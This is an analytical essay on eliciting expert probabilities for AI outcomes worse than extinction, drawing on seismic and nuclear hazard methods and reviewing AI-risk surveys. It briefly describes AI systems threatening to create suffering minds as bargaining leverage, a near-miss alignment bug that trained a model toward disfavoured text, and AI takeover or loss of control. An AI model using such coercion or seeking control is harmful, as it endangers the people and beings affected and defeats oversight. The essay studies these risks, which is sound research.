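# Eliciting probabilities for AI outcomes worse than extinction, with the methods of seismic and nuclear hazard analysis

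## Outcomes worse than extinction and the language of rare-event probability

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has yet occurred. Some researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence fear such outcomes more than human extinction. They worry that powerful AI could cause misery among enormous numbers of beings, or help someone else cause it. Few people have estimated the probability of these futures, and the published estimates come with little explanation of how they were made. Seismologists and nuclear safety analysts similarly have to estimate probabilities for earthquakes and reactor accidents so rare that no historical record is long enough to count them. Since the 1970s, they have developed formal procedures for getting these estimates from experts. Applying those procedures to s-risks requires first a clear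 idea of the event, and then a few terms from probability.

### What counts as an s-risk

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. They build on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's chart, which sorts bad events by how many people they affect and how severe they are. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a death is personal and terminal, and human extinction is terminal for everyone. Bostrom also included a "hellish" severity, one step worse than terminal, but gave no examples of it. Sotala and Gloor's examples are long torture followed by death for one person, and survival in conditions where most people suffer enormously for most of their lives for a civilization.

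Some evidence supports the part of that analogy about a single person. In a 2016 survey that Sotala and Gloor cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor concede that the patients were judging these states in advance and not from experience. Extending the finding from one life to a whole civilization is supported only by analogy.

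An s-risk need not be worse than extinction, though. A worse-than-extinction outcome is a future that someone judges worse than humanity dying out, usually because of the suffering in it. On a crude scale, a mostly happy life counts +1, a life that never starts counts 0, and a mostly unhappy life counts −1. An empty future scores zero, so a future scores below extinction if its unhappy lives outnumber its happy ones. Sotala and Gloor call this a net suffering outcome if it holds at some point in time, and a pan-generational net suffering outcome if it holds across everyone who will ever live. They also define an astronomical suffering outcome, which requires only that some fraction of the population experience far more suffering in total than has occurred in all of Earth's history.

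The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay from a research group that works on s-risks, describes a future where suffering is astronomical in this sense: 10^25 unhappy beings alongside 10^35 happy ones, or ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. An s-risk has come true in that future, yet it ranks far above extinction on the crude scale. A classical utilitarian, who lets happiness offset suffering, could accept it, while someone who holds that no amount of happiness makes up for torture could prefer that nobody existed. Two experts can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it is worse than extinction, so an elicitation has to ask them about the facts and leave that judgment for later.

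### Extinction and loss of control

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three endpoints of an AI catastrophe: the death of every human being; the collapse of civilization beyond recovery, perhaps with survivors; and humanity's permanent loss of influence over civilization's course, with no realistic way to regain it. People could live in material comfort after the third. None of the three definitions mentions suffering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and the gravest outcomes that some of them consider credible are the marginalization or extinction of humanity.

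An s-risk can occur without human extinction or loss of control over AI. An AI system that killed everyone and covered the planet with unfeeling factories would cause extinction but not an s-risk. A society that kept firm control of its AI systems and used trillions of sentient ones as cheap labor would produce an s-risk. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, accordingly doubts that aligning AI with human intent (getting it to pursue what people want it to pursue) is either necessary or sufficient for preventing s-risks. An AI takeover could also lead to an s-risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that an AI that took over and cared nothing for suffering might create suffering minds for even a slight gain. But a forecaster cannot get the probability of an s-risk by reducing the probability of AI takeover by some factor, because some routes to an s-risk involve no takeover.

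### Three causes and four routes through AI

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts s-risks by cause. An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way of pursuing some other goal happens to involve a lot of suffering. Factory farming is a present-day example of this mechanism, since keeping animals in miserable conditions is the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat. Farmers killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020, according to DiGiovanni, but Baumann does not count this as an s-risk because the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. An agential s-risk comes from deliberate harm, motivated by sadism, hatred or revenge. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent, as when wild animals suffer on a great many planets. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, because astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere.

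One specific way AI could lead to an s-risk is through conflict between powerful AI systems. Suppose two systems with incompatible goals bargain over the same resources, and one of them was built to care about suffering. The other can threaten to create suffering minds unless it gets its way. If bargaining fails and the second system carries out its threat, the result is an s-risk that neither system wanted for its own sake. DiGiovanni compares this to human wars, which happen even though they leave both sides worse off than a deal would have.

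Another is a narrowly failed attempt at alignment, which DiGiovanni calls a near miss. Most ways of getting an AI's goals wrong would leave it indifferent to suffering. If the designers almost succeed, the AI cares a great deal about suffering, and a small mistake can then make it pursue suffering instead of avoiding it. A low-stakes version happened at OpenAI in 2019, when engineers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug caused it to be trained to produce that text.

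Cruel people could also control the AI. A sadistic ruler with a powerful and obedient system could punish enemies on a larger scale and for longer than any past tyrant did. DiGiovanni cites findings that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism tend to go together, which suggests that people who enjoy causing harm may be unusually good at gaining power. Progress on alignment could make such punishment easier, since the AI would do what the ruler asked.

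Another s-risk involves digital minds created for profit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of digital slavery, in which trillions of artificial minds do computational work under terrible conditions because that is efficient. According to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), the danger is greatest if AI systems are conscious and society largely fails to recognize it. The risk depends mainly on whether software can suffer at all and whether its suffering would be profitable. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's worry that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive workers, but also the economist Robin Hanson's expectation that emulated human brains would work most of the time and be generally happy. DiGiovanni thinks this s-risk is unlikely by default if minds that feel little or no suffering are very easy to design.

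Digital labor is the only incidental route among these. DiGiovanni classifies the others as agential because in each, some agent creates suffering on purpose, even if only as leverage.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* bases much of its case on the argument that even if each route is improbable, the chance that at least one occurs is higher. That is correct, but four routes with a probability of one in 1,000 each have a combined probability of at most four in 1,000, and less if they tend to occur together. The four AI routes share at least one condition, very capable AI, and several become far worse if digital minds can suffer. The total could also be higher than the known routes suggest, since Baumann warns that all of his examples together might be only a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest being ones nobody has thought of.

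Sotala and Gloor call s-risks comparable in probability to extinction, while DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. These statements might be compatible, since DiGiovanni is talking only about the worst s-risks, but readers can't tell without a stated severity, time period and numerical probability.

### Annual frequency and probability over a century

Earthquake and reactor analysts usually work with annual frequencies, meaning the expected number of events per year. Debates about AI more often concern the chance that something happens at least once by a certain date. If an event has the same frequency *f* every year, and one occurrence does not affect the next, the probability of at least one occurrence in *t* years is

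P = 1 − e^(−ft)

For a frequency of one in 10,000 per year over 100 years, *ft* is 0.01 and P is 1 − e^(−0.01), or 0.00995, just under 1 percent. Multiplying the frequency by the number of years gives nearly the same result when events are rare, but overstates the probability when they are common. At one in 100 per year, multiplying gives 100 percent over a century, while the formula gives 63 percent. A frequency of one in a hundred million per year, at the low end of what these analysts handle, becomes one in a million per century.

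A constant rate is a reasonable first assumption for many earthquake sources but a poor one for AI, because the danger from AI depends on systems that change from year to year. A forecaster can still give a probability for the whole century, but dividing it by a hundred does not give the probability for any particular year.

### Exceedance curves

Disasters also come in sizes, and a single frequency hides that. An exceedance curve gives, for each level of severity, the probability that events go beyond it in a stated period. The standard method for earthquakes, probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), produces such a curve for one site. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, describe it as an estimate of how likely the ground motion there is to exceed various levels in a given future period. For an invented site, with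 shaking measured as a fraction of the acceleration of gravity (*g*), three points on the curve might be:

| Level of shaking | Annual frequency of anything stronger |
|---|---|
| 0.1 *g* | 1 in 100 |
| 0.3 *g* | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.6 *g* | 1 in 10,000 |

The curve never rises, since every earthquake that exceeds 0.6 *g* also exceeds 0.3 *g*. Subtracting one row from another gives the frequency of shaking between the two levels. For example, shaking between 0.1 and 0.3 *g* occurs nine times in 1,000 years on average.

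An exceedance curve for AI outcomes would plot the probability of exceeding each amount of suffering, but suffering has no agreed unit. If it had one, "the probability of an s-risk" would be the height of the curve at one very high level, and experts who disagreed about where "astronomical" begins could still debate the same curve.

### Chance and ignorance

Experts can draw different curves for the same site because their knowledge is incomplete. Budnitz and the other members of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) call this epistemic uncertainty and distinguish it from aleatory uncertainty. As the National Academies relay the definitions, aleatory uncertainty is the variability inherent in a random phenomenon, and epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge of the phenomenon, which limits how well anyone can model it. More data and research may reduce epistemic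 uncertainty but cannot reduce aleatory uncertainty.

When someone throws a die, uncertainty about which face will come up is aleatory. Uncertainty about whether the die is loaded is epistemic, and a few hundred throws would greatly reduce it. Reactor analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly treat the random events inside a risk model as aleatory and doubts about how to formulate the model as epistemic. On an exceedance graph, aleatory uncertainty determines the shape of each curve, while epistemic uncertainty is the reason there are many curves, one for each model that might be right.

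Uncertainty about whether a given kind of software can suffer is epistemic, because the question already has an answer that nobody knows. Whether a particular standoff between two AI systems ends in a deal might depend on chance. Most of the disputed questions about s-risks look epistemic, so evidence could change the probability estimates a great deal.

### Why the mean can lie far above the median

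Suppose an analyst gives 90 percent credence to a model in which the probability of some disaster over the next century is one in a million, and 10 percent to a model in which it is one in 100.

Her median, the middle of her range of belief, is one in a million. Her 95th percentile, the value that she is 95 percent sure the true figure does not exceed, is one in 100. Her mean weights each figure by its credence:

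0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The mean is one in 1,000, a thousand times the median, and nearly all of it comes from the model that she thinks is probably wrong. If she had to bet on the disaster, she should use the mean, because it is her overall probability that the disaster happens. But it is a bad description of what she mostly believes. Neither model gives that figure, and research that settled which model was right would raise her estimate tenfold or lower it a thousandfold.

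Distributions like this, with a long tail on the high side, are called skewed. Hazard analysts often use a lognormal distribution for them, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, and the 95th percentile is e^(1.645σ) times the median. When the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the mean is about 2.7 times the median, and when it is a hundred times the median, the mean is about 50 times the median. When the ratio exceeds roughly 220, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile. With uncertainty that wide, two people can summarize the same beliefs, one by the median and one by the mean, and appear to disagree sharply.

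### How formal elicitation developed

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts, with recorded questions, recorded reasons and rules for combining the answers. Unlike a poll, it leaves a record that lets outsiders check how each expert understood the question and why they answered as they did. In *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, written for the NRC, Xing and Morrow (2024) see a need for expert judgment when data are sparse or do not apply, uncertainty is great, or an issue is too complex to model accurately. S-risks from AI meet all of these conditions, and Baumann adds that forecasters lack clear feedback on whether they were right.

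The nuclear industry faced the problem of estimating rare-event probabilities early because it had few accidents to count. In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), directed by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team broke reactor accidents into chains of smaller failures, such as a pipe breaking and then a pump failing to start, and estimated the frequency of a core melt at roughly one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Where operating records were lacking, the analysts estimated failure rates by judgment. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the general method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in early 1979.

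The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered severe accidents at five American reactors. Reviewers of the 1987 draft objected to its choice and use of experts. For the final version, published in 1990, the project convened panels that included outside specialists, trained the panelists in probability and gave them time to prepare. Interviewers then questioned the experts and wrote down their reasoning, and analysts averaged the answers with equal weights.

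In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, each ran a landmark PSHA study using experts. The two studies got very different answers for many of the same sites in the central and eastern United States. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the institute then sponsored SSHAC, the seven-member committee that wrote the 1997 guidance, to work out how to do such a study. Budnitz and colleagues' most important conclusion was that PSHA results differed because of procedure rather than seismology. Much of their guidance is therefore about how to run a study, and it formally defines the role of whoever has to turn the experts' judgments into a single result.

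## What has been estimated so far

Forecasts of AI catastrophe have mostly come from simpler procedures than the one SSHAC described. Researchers have surveyed experts by email, and journalists have collected remarks from interviews. Nearly all the resulting estimates are for human extinction or something close to it. The most elaborate exercise was a forecasting tournament in 2022.

### A tournament built around persuasion

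The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 forecasters, of whom 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general, and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions.

The tournament had four stages. Forecasters first worked alone, then discussed their answers in teams made up entirely of experts or entirely of superforecasters. In the third stage, the organizers merged the two kinds of team so that experts and superforecasters could try to persuade each other. In the fourth, each merged team read another team's arguments. Forecasters wrote down their reasons, and the organizers paid prizes for good ones. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so on the long-run questions the organizers rewarded people for predicting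 other participants' answers.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent.

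The medians don't show most of the disagreement. Among experts and superforecasters together, the 5th percentile for extinction caused by AI was about one in a million and the 95th was 37 percent, leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero. The AI experts' median is also uncertain, because the group was small. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.49 to 10 percent for that median.

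Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. The format may be part of the reason. In comments on the announcement, participants described slow written exchanges, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question by then. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

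But the two sides also disagreed about AI itself. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype of the kind that had led to disappointment before. In a separate survey of the participants, superforecasters gave a 0.225 percent probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, or 1 percent assuming that human-level or transformative AI arrives by 2070. Doubts about whether powerful AI is coming therefore explain part of the gap, but even the 1 percent estimate is well below the 3 percent that AI experts gave without that assumption.

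People who gave high probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological disasters, so some of the disagreement may come from a general sense of how fragile humanity is, which no argument about AI would change.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, offering payment and describing the subject only as the future of AI progress. Of these, 2,778 people, or about 15 percent, took part.

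One question was about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that such machines would eventually exist and divided 100 percent probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The best was "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" and the worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." The median probability for the worst category was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the mean fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023.

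AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction, picked at random:

| Event in the 2023 question | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

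The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if researchers had stable probabilities in mind, large random groups of them should have given consistent medians.

The same survey produced a larger inconsistency about dates. Respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50 percent chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Grace and her coauthors treat such effects as evidence that even the averaged forecasts are not an accurate guide.

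The 2023 results are still the standard comparison. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, described the 2024 results as coming soon. Traders on the prediction market Manifold at one point gave a 69 percent chance, in *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, that the next survey's median would exceed 5 percent.

### Objections to the survey questions

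Several researchers objected to the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part because he thought many questions came from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause doom. Some questions, including the five-category one, required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. The three extinction questions did not require this assumption but got similar answers.

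Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part, complaining that the questions specified no mechanism for extinction and left unclear what the AI could do and when. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who did not respond to her invitation, suspected that junior researchers who want to be heard are more likely to answer than busy senior ones. Grace and colleagues found, however, that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes.

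Other critics pointed to funding from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and often ranks AI among the main threats to humanity. Grace replied that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little incentive to please anyone. She also argued that the results do not come from an excess of worried researchers among the respondents. The invitation did not mention risk, 95 percent of respondents reached the end, and those who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists did not produce that figure, but it also means that many respondents had barely considered the subject.

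Dietterich's other criticism is harder to answer. He doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis, and notes that nobody asks them to back up their predictions. Grace largely accepts this and calls the forecasts rough estimates that should lead to more dedicated analysis. She defends them mainly as evidence against the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Another concern is that people write 5 percent when they mean something far smaller. An experiment strengthened this concern when a different question format lowered the public's answers by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace replies that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not to 5. That seems right, but she adds that many answers of 0 and 1 percent might stand for tiny fractions of a percent. Such rounding doesn't affect a median of 5 percent, but it would matter a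 great deal in a survey about s-risks if most experts thought them less likely than 1 percent.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers questions about AI in successive waves. In the eighth wave, the institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about topics including AI's overall impact on society, as described in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

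*Introducing LEAP* misreported an early result from this panel. It gave the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23 percent, but the panelists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone who was certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose it could give that answer without assigning a 23 percent probability to anything. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out.

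Some recent groups have given much higher figures than AI Impacts' respondents did. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related work, gave a median probability of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. At a Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience answered a slightly changed version of the first AI Impacts extinction question. Their median before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent range. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of a group that resembled junior AI professionals gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability above 10 percent. People in these groups had sought out the subject, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

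*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists well-known people's estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI, which range from below 0.01 percent for the AI scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety. The event being estimated varies. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use "doom" for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or loss of control over society.

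Time spans differ as well. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. An Anthropic safety researcher gave more than 10 percent for the next ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Though the percentages are similar, the second claim is much stronger if Nanda was thinking of a century.

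Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess."

### Numbers that draw on one another

Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential-risk estimates, warns that they are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers or talked at length. The dozens of estimates therefore probably carry less weight than they would if people had reached them separately.

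In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. He multiplied a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20 percent chance that they then lose control of their future. He based the 50 percent partly on surveys of AI experts. Two years later, the persuasion tournament's background material on AI listed Ord's figure among seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 percent. The AI experts' final median of 3 percent was close to the estimates they had read, and nobody knows how much of it came from their own reasoning.

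Estimates from language models have the same problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the first AI Impacts extinction question. Such models learn from text that probably includes the surveys, Ord's book and many arguments about both, so their answers add little independent evidence.

Ord showed his arithmetic, whereas the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he had made his number up. Christiano estimated in 2019 that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, and said he would give different numbers if asked again. James Fodor, who answered Ord with an estimate of 0.05 percent, wrote that there was not enough information for sensible estimates and that he gave his own largely to show how much he disagreed.

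Specialists report similarly low confidence in their estimates. In August 2020, a survey went to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, they estimated the probability that each of several scenarios was responsible. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing answers at random and 6 meant being as certain as people are about the odds of a fair die.

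Self-selection affects the tournament as well as the smaller polls. About 42 percent of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of its superforecasters. Self-selection may have raised the experts' estimates, since people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to join the movement. The higher estimates could also reflect what the experts learned by studying the arguments. We can't distinguish these explanations from the medians alone.

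### What happens to s-risks in these surveys

This literature contains almost no numerical probabilities for s-risks. The copy of Aird's database last updated in May 2020 covers AI, pandemics, nuclear war, nanotechnology, climate change and exploding stars, but has no entry for an s-risk. Researchers who study s-risks have tended to compare them with extinction only in words.

The closest available estimates are for broader or related events. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), survey respondents gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Müller and Bostrom explained the worst category as "existential catastrophe," where AI Impacts later used "human extinction." An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so it can include a lasting dystopia.

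| Source and date of estimate | Event | Time span | Figure | Stated basis | Would an s-risk count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference poll, 2008, in Aird | Human extinction from "superintelligent AI" | By 2100 | 5% (median) | Attendees' answers | Only if humans also die out |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" impact on humanity | Long run, if human-level AI exists | 18% (mean) | Survey answers | Probably, if it ruins humanity's future |
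| Christiano, 2019, in Aird | Loss of the future's expected value through failure to align AI | None | About 10% | "Made up" | Yes, if misaligned AI causes it, but this is not a probability |
| Ord, 2020, in Aird | Existential catastrophe from "unaligned AI" | By 2120 | About 10% | 50% × 20% | If unaligned AI causes it and humanity's potential is lost |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) | Written reasons and debate | Only if humans also die out |
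| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" impact on humanity | Long run, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% (median) | Survey answers | Probably, if humans are the victims |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% (median) | Survey answers | Only if humans die out or lose power |

Even the broadest AI Impacts question is a poor substitute for one about s-risks. It is about the impact on humanity, so a respondent could reasonably ignore suffering among digital minds. If people lived in luxury on the labor of trillions of miserable AI systems, that respondent might call the result extremely good. The 5 percent median is therefore not an upper limit on the probability of an s-risk.

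In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), AI Impacts noted that the separate extinction questions in the 2022 survey had produced medians of 5 and 10 percent, and guessed that much of the worst category, "extremely bad," consisted of disasters on the scale of extinction. Grace later acknowledged that the balance between literal extinction, disempowerment and other extremely bad outcomes is unclear. Some respondents had written in risks other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. The medians cannot show the balance because the extinction questions also include disempowerment.

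The specialists surveyed in August 2020 had a more detailed list that named five scenarios: a hostile superintelligence, many influence-seeking AIs, AIs that pursue easily measured goals, war, and deliberate misuse. None was defined by suffering. A sadistic ruler's use of AI might count as misuse, but an s-risk from digital labor would probably belong under "other scenarios." That category received the highest median probability, 20 percent, and most of the scenarios respondents described there had no public write-up.

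Reanalyzing the old answers would not recover the missing probabilities. Suppose one researcher gives 4.9 percent to extinction and 0.1 percent to a future of extreme human suffering, while another gives 2.5 percent to each. Both would put 5 percent in the "extremely bad" category, although their probabilities for the second outcome differ by a factor of 25.

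## Defining the event so that every expert estimates the same thing

Hazard analysts avoid ambiguous categories like "extremely bad" by defining the event before anyone estimates its probability. They specify a physical quantity, a place and a period, and list the causes that experts should exclude from their estimates.

Xing and Morrow make defining the event the first of their ten steps for an elicitation, partly because experts in earlier NRC projects had often understood the same question differently. They want study leaders to review the key definitions and assumptions again just before the experts give their judgments, and to draw out unstated assumptions. Comparing these assumptions often reduces the spread in the answers by removing differences that came from how experts understood the question rather than from disagreement about the hazard.

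### The scope of a pipe-break study

A loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) is a break that lets cooling water escape from a reactor. American rules required reactors to cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest cooling pipe, which engineers considered extremely unlikely. The NRC wanted to know whether a smaller break would be a more sensible requirement. No medium or large LOCA had happened, so the NRC asked twelve experts how often to expect breaks of each size (*Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, 2008).

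The panel agreed that a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) is a breach that leaks faster than the plant can normally replace the water. It measured severity in gallons lost per minute and set six thresholds, from 100 to 500,000. The experts estimated how often leaks would exceed each threshold, which gave points on an exceedance curve. Earlier studies had used ranges, such as 1,500 to 5,000 gallons per minute, but the panel chose thresholds because they suited the experts' calculations.

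The panel considered the average American reactor of each of the two main types, rather than a single site. The NRC told the experts to take account of a weak design if 20 plants shared it, but to ignore a peculiarity of one or two plants. The experts gave estimates for reactors after 25, 40 and 60 years of operation. In a trial run, NRC staff had tried to cover 35 years in a single estimate, and many found it too difficult.

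The NRC did not specify whether the 40-year figure meant the frequency in that year or the average over the years leading up to it. It thought the difference mattered little because it expected frequencies to change gradually. A panel on AI could not assume gradual change, since the danger in 2060 might be very different from the average danger between now and then.

The NRC also left out several causes of pipe breaks:

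| What the NRC left out | Its reason | A similar exclusion in an AI study |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes and other rare shocks | They depend heavily on the individual plant, and many panelists lacked the expertise | Wars and other crises that change how people use AI |
| Counterfeit materials, skipped inspections and blatant rule-breaking | Regulators would find and correct poor safety practices | Deliberate harm |
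| Changes in operating practice, such as large power increases | The effects were very uncertain, and past experience might no longer apply | New AI capabilities and new uses |

Rule-breaking was not fully excluded. Some of the recorded failures involved poor practice, so experts who extrapolated from the records also assumed that it would continue at about the same rate.

### How exclusions make a number small

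An older study of the same kind of accident shows how much excluding one cause can change an estimate. *Probability of Pipe Failure in the Reactor Coolant Loops of Westinghouse PWR* (Holman and Chou, 1985) estimated how often the main cooling pipes would break completely at Westinghouse reactors east of the Rocky Mountains. For breaks that start as cracks in the welds, the median was about four in a trillion per plant per year. But an earthquake could also break a pipe indirectly, by breaking the supports under heavy equipment such as a steam generator. The median for these indirect breaks was one in ten million, more than 20,000 times as high.

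Both figures are correct answers to different questions. If Holman and Chou had published only the figure for cracks, a reader could have mistaken it for the total chance of a complete break.

Their earthquake estimates also depended on scope. For the San Onofre plant in California, they first used a hazard curve that left out the strongest earthquakes. When they added earthquakes much larger than the one the plant was designed to survive, the median estimate rose from about five in 100 million to about five in a million. They also assumed flawless design and construction. When they tested some plausible errors, they found that only very serious ones would change the result much, but they conceded that such a limited study could not settle the question.

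The NRC treated its panel's figures as incomplete. To choose a new break size for the rules, the NRC staff started from the size that the panel's results put at one break in 100,000 years. They then adjusted it for causes the panel had not addressed, and ran a separate study of earthquakes. An exclusion does little harm if someone later estimates what was left out, but it does a lot of harm when people quote the number without listing its exclusions, as they usually do with probabilities of AI doom.

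### Why an s-risk estimate has to include deliberate harm

An AI panel that left out deliberate harm would miss most of the routes to an s-risk described earlier, including threats between AI systems and punishment by a sadistic ruler. The NRC could leave out cheating partly because it expected inspectors to catch it. For s-risks, much of what the experts need to estimate is whether anyone would catch and stop the person or system causing the harm.

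The 2017 talk *S-risks*, from the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), attributes only a tiny part of the worry to evil intent and considers accidents and conflict more plausible causes. But 80,000 Hours' *S-risks*, a profile by a career-advice organization, counts such conflicts as intentional harm, along with hatred and cruelty. An instruction to "ignore deliberate harm" would therefore lead some experts to exclude only sadism and others to exclude threats too.

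A panel could avoid this by including every cause and recording accidents, threats and cruelty separately. The NRC recommended something similar for stuck valves and other failures of moving parts, which it could count from operating records. It recommended estimating these failures separately and adding those estimates to the panel's figures.

Excluding changes in practice would be even worse in a study of AI, because experts would have to assume that people use today's systems in today's ways until 2100. That would rule out most of the futures that worry s-risk researchers.

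### How much suffering, and whose

Sotala and Gloor's definition uses all the suffering on Earth so far as its yardstick. Nobody has measured that total, and it depends on whose suffering is included. Someone who includes every wild animal that ever lived sets a far higher threshold than someone who includes only people.

If the definition counts animals, farming alone could exceed a low threshold. If each of the roughly 70 billion land animals that farmers kill in a year suffered severely for one week, the total would be about 1.3 billion animal-years of severe suffering. The definition therefore has to include only additional suffering, meaning suffering that would not have occurred if AI had stopped advancing at some stated date.

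Even duration is ambiguous for digital minds. The Foundational Research Institute retells an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man wants an uploaded human mind to work as a virtual butler. When she refuses, he speeds up her time so that she goes through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Clock time would count only those seconds. The question should therefore specify experienced time, although the answer then depends on how fast future minds will run.

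Intensity is harder to define. An hour of agony and a month of dull misery might be equally bad, or one might be far worse, and expertise in AI doesn't help anyone decide. A panel can set a minimum intensity, illustrated with familiar cases such as the pain of an untreated serious burn, and count only the time spent above it.

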